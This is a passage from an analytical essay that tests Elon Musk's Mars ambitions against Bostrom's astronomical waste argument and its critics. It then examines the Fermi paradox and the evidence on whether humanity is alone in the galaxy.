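These are reasonable tests of effective altruism, but the hunger example is a weaker test of longtermism. A longtermist might also have turned down the World Food Program, believing that $6 billion would do more good preventing pandemics. A better test is whether Musk ever compared Mars with such alternatives, as claim 5 requires.

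### Influence, agreement or justification

Salon's writer argues that Musk's decisions "make the most sense if one takes him to be a Bostromian longtermist", citing parallels between Musk and Bostrom. Both men want to settle space and improve human brains with technology, both worry about dangerous AI, and both are said to worry that less gifted people have more children. The last parallel is weak, since the writer admits that Musk has never used the eugenic phrases in question. The parallel about space is also weaker than it looks, because Bostrom advises utilitarians in his paper to put safety ahead of speed.

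The dates also suggest that Bostrom's ideas were not the source of Musk's space programme. Deccan Herald traces Musk's interest in Mars to 2001, when he gave $5,000 to the Mars Society, a group started by the engineer Robert Zubrin, who had written a book urging people to settle the planet. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, the year Bostrom published his paper on existential risks and a year before "Astronomical Waste" appeared. MacAskill's book, and Musk's praise for it, came some twenty years later. Musk didn't need Bostrom's ideas to start a rocket company, though he may have come across them early on, and they may have strengthened his resolve.

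Longtermist influence on Musk is much more plausible on AI. He recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and paid for AI safety research the next year. He also picked up some of Bostrom's vocabulary. In a 2017 email about his pay at Tesla, he wrote of "minimizing existential risk by putting the money toward Mars". In December 2024, according to Scientific American's *Why Elon Musk’s ‘Fork in the Road’ Is Really a Dead End*, he wrote of wanting civilisation to pass "the Fermi Great Filters". The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. But Musk could have picked up these terms without taking his aims from longtermist writing.

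Musk's own account of his aims best fits the idea that he reached a similar view separately. In a 2022 TED interview quoted by Salon, he described his "driving philosophy" as expanding the scope and scale of consciousness, "biological and digital", in order to understand the universe. The repost and his praise for MacAskill came that same year, but he gave much the same reason as he had at Caltech a decade earlier. He didn't appeal to the well-being of future people, which is central to Bostrom's calculation. In a 2017 article on Mars quoted by Tabas, Musk argued that humanity must spread out or face "some eventual extinction event", without estimating how many future lives were at stake.

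Musk's critics suspect that longtermism appeals to him because it excuses what he already wants to do. The New Statesman called it "no surprise" that some of the world's most powerful people were "seizing on" MacAskill's ideas. Deccan Herald reports a similar complaint, that longtermism gives the projects of wealthy technologists "a sheen of morality". If they are right, Musk adopted the philosophy after he had chosen his goals, either cynically or because he sincerely welcomed a flattering account of his work.

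When critics attacked Musk's wealth in 2021, he appealed to the light of consciousness rather than to longtermism. If he were using longtermism to deflect criticism, he would probably have invoked it then. He had been citing the light of consciousness as a moral defence of SpaceX since at least 2014, long before MacAskill's book gave him another.

The suspicion is better founded about existential risk, because Musk applies the idea so widely. In 2023 he said that AI smarter than any human was potentially the most pressing existential risk, which is close to Bostrom's own concern. In February 2025 he wrote that "the biggest existential danger to humanity" was AI programmed with the "woke mind virus", his term for progressive ideas he dislikes. That year he also told a crowd that a judicial election in Wisconsin, on which he had spent heavily, might affect "the entire destiny of humanity".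 Deccan Herald remarks that, for Musk, any threat he is fighting is existential by definition.

His views on altruism had also moved away from those of effective altruists. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He added that empathy is good, but that people need to "think it through" and not respond like robots. Effective altruists also distrust giving based on feeling alone, but they conclude that people should help strangers abroad more effectively. Musk was explaining why the government should spend less on them.

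## The astronomical waste argument, worked through

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which Musk reposted in 2022, is the most exact statement of the expansion aim. Bostrom starts from the fact that stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives, so each year of delay in settling the universe means fewer such lives are ever lived. Bostrom estimates how many are lost, and on that estimate it seems best to settle space as fast as possible. He then argues that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, which makes the paper awkward to cite in support of settling Mars quickly.

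### How many lives a second

Bostrom limits his calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. His larger estimate assumes that people could live as simulations on computers:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. One around every star would make 10⁵⁵ in total.
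3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives.
5. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

His smaller estimate leaves out the computers. He supposes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth today. Ten trillion stars would then hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, which Bostrom gives as "over" 10¹³. Each second's loss would be several thousand times the Earth's present population. He also mentions a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, which the astronomer Milan Ćirković based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom doesn't rely on it because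 it assumes that people could use all the lost energy.

The two main estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ entirely because the larger one counts simulated people. If such people would not be conscious, the difference disappears. The smaller estimate avoids that problem, but it assumes that ten billion people could live around an average star, and nobody knows whether they could.

In both estimates, unused energy is lost for good, so delay means that fewer people ever live. If the stars' energy stayed available until people arrived, a late start would postpone those lives without preventing any of them.

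The argument depends on its moral assumptions at least as much as on its physics. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place. He thinks the argument would still hold with weaker versions of these assumptions. For example, someone who cares about diversity as well as total happiness might think the thousandth similar civilisation adds less than the first. That person would still see an enormous loss, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps adding up.

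Bostrom says his conclusion can also survive some discounting of the future, but this holds only for very low rates. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so 10³⁸ such lives would together count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one. Filling the supercluster would take far longer than 10,000 years, since the Virgo cluster is 50 million light years away (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Like Bostrom, most philosophers who write on the subject oppose discounting a life merely because of its date, but a reader who applies an ordinary economic discount rate can reject his conclusion.

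### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that even if a second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, utilitarians shouldn't do everything they can to speed up technology, because people might never settle space at all, and then all the lives possible there would be lost.

Suppose a settled future lasts *T* years and produces a total value *V* at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years loses *d/T* of that value, while raising the chance of reaching that future by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *V*. The gain equals the loss when Δ*p* = *d/T*. If *T* is a billion years, raising the chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian.

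This formula slightly understates the case for safety. Delay loses something only if people would otherwise have survived to settle space. If their chance of doing so is one half, the expected loss halves, and a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 20 million years.

By the same formula, settling space one year sooner gains a billionth of *V*, so it justifies adding at most one in a billion to the risk of extinction. A ten-year head start justifies at most one in 100 million. Nobody can measure a space programme's effect on human survival that precisely. In practice, someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning would ask whether a project makes extinction more or less likely and almost ignore how much time it saves.

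Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, provides a check from cosmology. Space is expanding, apparently at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving beyond the reach of even a ship travelling at the speed of light. Ord puts the current radius of the reachable region at 16.5 billion light years, and it shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume annually, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three of its 20 billion galaxies move out of reach every year.

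The table compares the two kinds of loss. Each percentage is also roughly the largest added risk of extinction that a total utilitarian should accept to avoid the delay.

| Delay | Share lost, if the future lasts a billion years | Share of reachable galaxies lost, from Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.2% |
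| 100 million years | 10% | 2% |

Ord's estimate gives a fifth as much reason to hurry as the billion-year calculation. The two losses are separate, since stars within reach burn down while others recede, but together they come to only 1.2 parts in a billion a year. Ord had already warned in *The precipice* (2020) against concluding that humanity needs "a grand strategy of haste". His figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, which he says is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies might never move out of reach, and there would be even less reason to hurry.

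Musk can reasonably reply that if the opportunity to leave Earth may soon close, as he fears, going sooner makes humanity safer. Suppose that humans face a 20% risk of extinction per century while they live only on Earth, and none once they have a second home. The risk is then about 0.2% a year, so founding the second home a year sooner adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. On these assumptions, there is a strong case for hurrying to Mars, because by Bostrom's arithmetic a gain of that size is worth 2 million years of delay. But this holds only because the example assumes that a second home would end the risk.

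### If never existing harms nobody

Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the argument at its first step, because the people whose lives are lost to delay never exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and argued that the second would be much worse because it would also prevent all future lives. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse mainly because the remaining 1% die too.

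A strict person-affecting view also has trouble explaining how a policy can harm people in the distant future. Almost anything people do today changes who meets whom and which children they have, so it changes who will exist in a few centuries. If a government buries waste that leaks in 300 years, the victims would probably never have been born under a different policy. Bostrom notes in his 2003 paper that, on this view, our effects on which future people exist give us no general moral reason to act. Its defenders can therefore avoid the astronomical waste argument, but they must also dismiss much ordinary concern about the future.

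Bostrom then asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If no one alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress. He considers this a disaster comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else. However, he argues that we should assign at least about a 1% chance to a medical breakthrough that halts ageing, or to something similar. Some people now alive might then live for billions of years, provided the technology arrived before they died. Person-affecting utilitarians therefore have to weigh faster technological progress against safety, while total utilitarians should always put safety first.

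Bostrom has since worked out the case for speed in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should build AI far more capable than themselves, considering only the interests of those already alive. His simplest model compares building it now with never building it:

- Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live.
- With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
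- There is a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once.

Building it lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the promised gain. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. Because the formula considers only the average lifespan, it would also justify killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

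In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in most of them is no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow. He recommends moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly to study the finished system before releasing it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the choice of moral theory. In the model, a person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so when the starting risk from AI is low, waiting a year is worthwhile for them only if it reduces that risk by at least about 2.4 percentage points. A total utilitarian who thought the wait would also delay space settlement by a year would accept it for a reduction of one in a billion.

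Some readers took the 2026 paper as a sign that Bostrom had changed sides. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long admired Bostrom, describes it as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. However, Bostrom cites his 2003 paper in a footnote as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had meant to include an analysis from that point of view, set it aside to save space and might never write it. He also appears to have told a commenter on the LessWrong copy that the person-affecting stance is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

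This adds little to the case for Mars. In the 2026 paper, living people gain from speed because medicine saves them from old age, which a Martian settlement would not do.

### Bostrom's argument beside Musk's

Musk and Bostrom both want a future full of life among the stars, but they support it with different claims. Of the five claims behind Musk's mission, the first, that consciousness is rare, matters least to Bostrom's argument. His calculation would still hold if consciousness were common elsewhere, as long as nobody else had already settled the stars within our reach.

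They differ more on the second claim, about value. Bostrom counts lives worth living, and adds that people could judge a life by its relationships, character or appreciation of beauty as well as by its happiness. Most of these goods require consciousness, but consciousness doesn't guarantee them. A galaxy of conscious beings in constant pain would still fit Musk's phrase "light of consciousness", but Bostrom would have no reason to want it, and presumably Musk wouldn't want it either.

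The third claim is about danger. Musk and SpaceX see settlement as the remedy for danger, but Bostrom's paper treats it chiefly as the benefit that a catastrophe would take away. His definition of existential risk doesn't mention planets, and he never mentions Mars or claims that a colony there would be a good way to reduce risk.

Bostrom is, if anything, more extreme than Musk about priority, since he thinks utilitarians should devote all their efforts to one goal, reducing existential risk. But any project that reduces the risk serves that goal. By his arithmetic, a programme that reduced it by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth 100,000 years of delay, whether it built rockets or vaccine factories. A funder choosing between the two still has to compare how much each would reduce the risk, because the size of the universe multiplies the value of both equally.

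Of the three aims, Bostrom's values fit expansion, but for now he tells people who hold those values to act much like people whose aim is preservation. If a million people survived on Mars but could never grow in number or leave, that would satisfy the preservation aim but still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because almost all of humanity's potential would be gone. His paper gives little support to the understanding aim, since under his values discovery would matter only as part of what makes lives go well.

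Bostrom's larger estimate is closer to Musk's "sentient sun" than to his city on Mars. A computer powered by a single star would support 10²⁵ simulated people, while the city would house a million settlers. The difference in numbers is a reason to prefer the computer only if the simulated people would be conscious and glad to be alive.

### Persistent risk and the time of perils

Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will then last for something like a billion years. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption while accepting expected-value reasoning and, for the sake of argument, total utilitarianism. Many people believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important, but Thorstad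 argues that these beliefs are in tension.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose that people reduce this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and that later centuries remain as dangerous as before. If humanity survives this century, the expected value is five centuries' worth, counting this one. The reduction raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, so even removing the risk entirely is worth only one century.

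Under Thorstad's model, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation, not 10 million, because people who survive one danger soon face another.

Reducing risk is worth more if civilisation grows, because later centuries then hold more people. If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of each century might too. A 10% reduction in this century's risk is then worth 60.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, but about 75 million times if it is 0.2%. So growth can restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but mostly for people who already think the world is fairly safe. Thorstad also doubts that such growth is likely, because demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to begin soon.

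People who consider the present very dangerous can still defend Bostrom's conclusion if the danger will pass. Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". The table gives Thorstad's results for reducing a 20% risk by a tenth this century, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
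|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's formula comes close to Bostrom's exchange rate only if the future is safer still. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, the reduction is worth 160,000 centuries under the formula, or 16 million years, close to the 20 million years that Bostrom's rule gives for two percentage points. The two calculations are therefore compatible, and the philosophers disagree about how safe the future could become.

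Some writers hope that humanity will become wise enough to reduce risk this far, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled economic growth and found that richer societies could spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could be used to push one towards Earth.

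Musk makes the third argument, as Thorstad notes. Thorstad accepts that settling several planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but replies that such natural hazards are a tiny part of existential risk. He cites Ord's estimates that existential risk over the next century is one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in six overall. By those estimates, a Martian settlement that eliminated all natural risk would remove less than a thousandth of the total.

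Most of the remaining risk comes from people, above all from engineered diseases and AI. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also doubts that terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth with a disease would be unable to get it to Mars. He accepts Ćirković's point that settlements many light years apart would have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but that protection is millennia away, and the argument only works if the perils end soon.

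Matthew Rendall defends space settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), a reply to Thorstad. Other species survive better when they are widespread, and he thinks humans would too. War between planets would be difficult and have little point. Some settlements might cut off contact to escape a hostile AI, and humanity would still have a long future if only a few settlements survived.

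The disagreement depends on how many disasters would reach every settlement. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a 20% chance of dying out in any century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, which is as low as Bostrom's exchange rate requires. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys them all, the risk of extinction never falls below 1%, however many planets people settle. The value of reducing today's risk then falls from 160,000 centuries to 1.6. Rendall's argument is more persuasive for the distant future, when settlements could be light years apart, and Thorstad's is more persuasive for a planet as near as Mars.

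Thorstad doesn't assess whether a superintelligent AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, which he says would take more than one paper to do. If AI could do this, the best way to secure the future would be to make that AI safe, and a settlement on Mars would matter much less.

### Multiplying misery

The conclusion of Bostrom's calculation depends on whether lives in space would be worth living. If the average life there were worse than not existing, 10³⁸ of them a century would be an immense disaster, and delaying settlement would be better. Writers in this field call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks".

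The result could reverse even if many future lives were good. Suppose a bad life is *k* times as bad as a good life is good. The total becomes negative when bad lives make up more than 1/(1 + *k*) of all lives. That threshold is one half if good and bad lives weigh the same, and 1% if one life of torment cancels out 99 happy ones. Someone who thinks that no number of happy lives can make up for one life of torment will oppose expansion unless the risk of torment is zero. Even on Bostrom's smaller estimate, 1% of the population would be 10²¹ people, about ten billion times the number of humans who have ever lived.

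Bostrom calls it a "weak assumption" that the lives would be good. He argues that people commonly think present lives are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But being able to treat others well doesn't guarantee doing so. Rich countries could easily afford to give farm animals decent lives, yet they keep billions in cramped sheds. A civilisation that created simulated minds to work for it might treat them no better.

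Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives him a better answer. In a 2013 paper that Thorstad quotes, he defined it partly as the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". A future dominated by suffering would count as a catastrophe under that definition, so preventing it would be part of the same priority. Ord's arithmetic supports this answer because he applies it to quality as well as survival. He thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what people would do in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. Someone worried about suffering can accept that reasoning and ask for a long delay while people work out how to treat new kinds of minds. But this answer won't satisfy those who believe the risk of torment can never be low enough.

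The objection is a bigger problem for Musk's formulation than for Bostrom's. Bostrom can count the suffering against expansion, but in Musk's formulation the goal is to increase the scope and scale of consciousness, and suffering minds increase the scale just as happy ones do.

### Small chances of vast rewards

A final worry is about multiplying values by probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save one child's life for certain or buy a one-in-10²⁰ chance of bringing settlement forward by a second. If each second is worth 10²⁹ lives, the second option is worth a billion lives in expectation. Most people would think the donor mad to choose it. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it lets minute chances of enormous rewards override everything else.

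Persistent risk removes some of these cases by making the rewards smaller. Thorstad considers an action that reduces this century's extinction risk by one trillionth. On his simple model, the action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, which may be less than the value of helping several people out of poverty. On Bostrom's smaller estimate, a billion years of settlement would hold 10³⁰ lives, so the same reduction would be worth 10¹⁸ lives.

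Christian Tarsney proposes a different decision rule in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). One option "stochastically dominates" another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney's rule forbids choosing a dominated option and permits any other choice. The rule is stricter than it may sound, because nobody knows how much value the universe already contains, partly since it may be many times larger than the part we can observe. Tarsney argues that once people include this background uncertainty in both options, a moderately likely benefit is often enough to make one dominate the other, but a benefit with a sufficiently tiny probability is not. His rule therefore requires many sensible gambles but not the donor's absurd one.

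This worry probably doesn't undermine Bostrom's advice to humanity as a whole. An existential risk of one in six is not remote, and governments acting together might reduce it by a percentage point or more. On Ord's estimate of natural risk, a self-sufficient Mars could remove a risk of only one in 10,000, but people insure against many smaller risks. The worry is more serious for an individual donor, whose money is very unlikely to decide whether a Martian city survives.

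## Are we alone, and would it matter

Musk bases the first claim, that consciousness is rare, on the lack of evidence for life elsewhere. According to Rev's transcript of his Davos conversation, he said that "we don't know of life anywhere else", joked that SpaceX's satellites had never had to dodge an alien ship, and concluded that people should assume consciousness might exist only here. Later he said of aliens, "Maybe there are", and imagined starships finding the remains of long-dead civilisations. He seems to treat being alone as a working assumption that he would happily give up.

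### The satellites

The fact that no satellite has had to dodge an alien ship is very weak evidence that we are alone. Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds that we are alone by the probability of that observation if we are alone, divided by its probability if we are not. Here that ratio is only slightly above one. If we are alone in the galaxy, it is certain that no satellite will have to dodge an alien ship. If we are not, it is still almost certain, because a ship would have to arrive during the few years the satellites have been flying, pass through the thin shell of space they occupy, and fail to avoid them itself.

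Suppose the chance of all that is one in a million. Someone who began 50% confident that we are alone should then raise that to 50.000025%. Even if the chance were one in a hundred, the figure would rise only to 50.25%. More satellites would hardly help, because the main doubt is whether any ship would come.

The joke has a serious argument behind it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, while the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Any civilisation that wanted to settle it has had plenty of time to reach us. The absence of aliens from the whole solar system is therefore strong evidence that none arose nearby if civilisations usually spread and stay, but very weak evidence if they usually stay at home.

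### Why best guesses mislead

Most attempts to estimate the number of civilisations start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. People usually use one best guess for each factor, often get a large number, and then ask why we have found no other civilisations.

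In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each unknown factor. In their simple example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so finding it empty would be astonishing.

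But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. The average is still 100 civilisations because a few draws produce thousands, but in half of the draws the expected number is below about nine. Multiplying the best guesses gives only the average, which doesn't show the large chance of a very low result.

Sandberg and colleagues then apply the method to the Drake equation. First, they draw each factor at random from published estimates, which gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Second, they choose ranges that reflect their own view of the science, and the chances rise to 52% and 38%. With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is still 27 million, but the median is 0.32.

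Finally, they use Bayes' rule to take account of what people have failed to see. The results depend heavily on which observation they use.

| Observation | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found in a sample of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
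| No surveyed galaxy with a civilisation using most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever permanently settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is a serious version of the argument in Musk's satellite joke, and it changes the odds far more than decades of listening for radio signals. It also requires the strongest assumption, which is that some civilisations would settle the galaxy and never leave.

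The figures for the observable universe depend mostly on one judgement about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues set the middle estimate at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but allow a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A range that wide implies about a 39% chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10¹⁴. If life is that rare and the other factors have typical values, we are probably alone in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the chance that we are alone, before accounting for any observations, would fall from 38% to roughly 1%. Sandberg and colleagues defend the wide range by pointing out that nobody knows how life arose from chemistry. The 38% therefore reflects that ignorance, and one good experiment on the origin of life could change it a great deal.

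Their result also suggests that the absence of aliens, which Musk calls the scariest answer to the Fermi paradox, may be the most comforting one for anyone worried about human survival. If life hardly ever starts, we are already past the main obstacle, and our failure to see aliens is little evidence about our own prospects. In their calculations, that failure cuts the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but cuts the median lifespan of civilisations by about half at most. Musk therefore shouldn't use it to support his third claim, that consciousness is in danger.

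By the same reasoning, Mills and colleagues say, anyone who accepts the Great Filter should become more worried if explorers find traces of ancient life on Mars, because an easy start to life makes it more likely that the obstacle lies ahead. Musk's own settlers might be the ones to find such traces. He presumably knows the argument, since Rogelberg reports that he commissioned a sculpture of the Great Filter in 2022.

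### Loud aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, agree that our galaxy is probably otherwise empty, but think alien civilizations are filling the wider universe. They start from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps" to produce beings like us, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Later researchers have proposed more steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

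Humanity seems to have arrived oddly early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and their planets should have far better chances of producing advanced life. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless both advanced life takes fewer than three hard steps to evolve and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

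They explain the puzzle with a deadline. Some civilisations are "loud", or "grabby": they expand fast, last long, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who appears in empty space must appear early, as we did. On this model:

- loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe;
- about one arises per million galaxies;
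- each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies;
- our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we see no loud civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their light reaches a place only shortly before they do, so they would already have arrived at most places from which they could have been seen, and nobody like us would exist there. The explanation is clever, but it means that an empty sky cannot confirm the model. Support for the model comes from the puzzle of why we appeared so early in the universe's history, and from the assumption that our date is typical of the dates at which loud civilisations begin.

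Quiet civilisations could be more common than loud ones, but Hanson and colleagues find that this offers little hope to people searching for signals. Even if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, there must be over ten thousand of them for every loud one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, and over ten million before we should expect one to be active now. If the ratio is that high, our own chance of spreading through space is correspondingly small. Anyone who expects SpaceX's plans to succeed therefore has a reason to doubt that we will find other civilisations nearby.

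*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible, since we could overlook machines that spread without harvesting whole stars. The paper concludes that galaxy-wide energy use is rare or absent but that quiet machine expansion remains possible. It recommends looking for artefacts, such as in photographs of the Moon's surface. Until someone has looked properly, we can't be sure that nobody has settled nearby, which weakens the strongest observation in the table above.

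### Were the steps hard?

Mills and colleagues challenge the idea of hard steps itself. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and human beings. Each seems to have happened only once on Earth, and many people infer that each was improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that a step might have happened several times, but all the lineages except one died out without leaving a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed might have taken all the room, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could do the same.

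One of their examples is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Complex cells first acquired the machinery of photosynthesis directly from bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an ancestor of *Paulinella* seems to have done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

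Mills and colleagues also explain why humans took so long to appear. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need almost 90% of it. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Humans may have appeared late because there was too little oxygen before then. If so, intelligent life might arise fairly predictably on planets that develop as Earth did, although nobody knows how many do.

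They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and showing that a step could have happened more than once is easier than showing that it did. But if they are right, Hanson and colleagues lose much of their reason for thinking that we are early. The puzzle would then depend mainly on whether the planets of small, very long-lived stars are well suited to life. Musk's case would also be weaker, because technological life could be much more common than he assumes. Telescopes may eventually help settle the question. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets, at least the early steps were probably easy.

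### What the searches rule out

Radio searches have improved a good deal, but they still can't rule out a great many civilisations. When astronomers check *n* stars and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is below roughly 3/*n*. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) applies a version of this formula to observations from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. He finds that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years has a transmitter that is always on and strong enough to detect. If the same limit applied to 100 billion stars, there could still be six million such transmitters. If they pointed at Earth only 1% of the time, the limit would be a hundred times higher.

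*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) reports a tighter limit for very powerful transmitters. It re-examines a survey by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, and counts all the stars that happened to be in the telescope's view, about six million according to a model of the galaxy. Within about 8,000 light years, at most one star system in 100,000 has a transmitter that is on most of the time and at least as bright as one sending 5 × 10¹⁶ watts in every direction. That is about 2,500 times humanity's rate of energy use, though a narrow beam aimed at us would need far less power.

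*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) uses a sky survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico, which observed each patch of sky for only a few seconds at a time. The survey could easily have missed a transmitter that switched on only now and then.

The silence so far may not be surprising. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model planets on which life can begin, become intelligent, reach a "Space Age" and fall back again. They estimate the chance that a signal would have reached Earth during the 65 years or so in which we could have noticed it. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance across a wide range of assumptions is below 42%. It is below 6% if planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce a technological civilisation.

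Suppose we would have a 6% chance of hearing from aliens if they existed. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing would then raise a 50% belief that we are alone to about 52%. If the chance were 42%, the belief would rise to about 63%. Musk is right that we have no evidence of aliens, but we would not expect much so far even if they existed.

### Minds that build nothing

All of this research concerns technology detectable from far away, but Musk's claim is about consciousness, which can exist without technology. Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right that we are the only civilisation in the galaxy, millions of other planets in it could have conscious animals.

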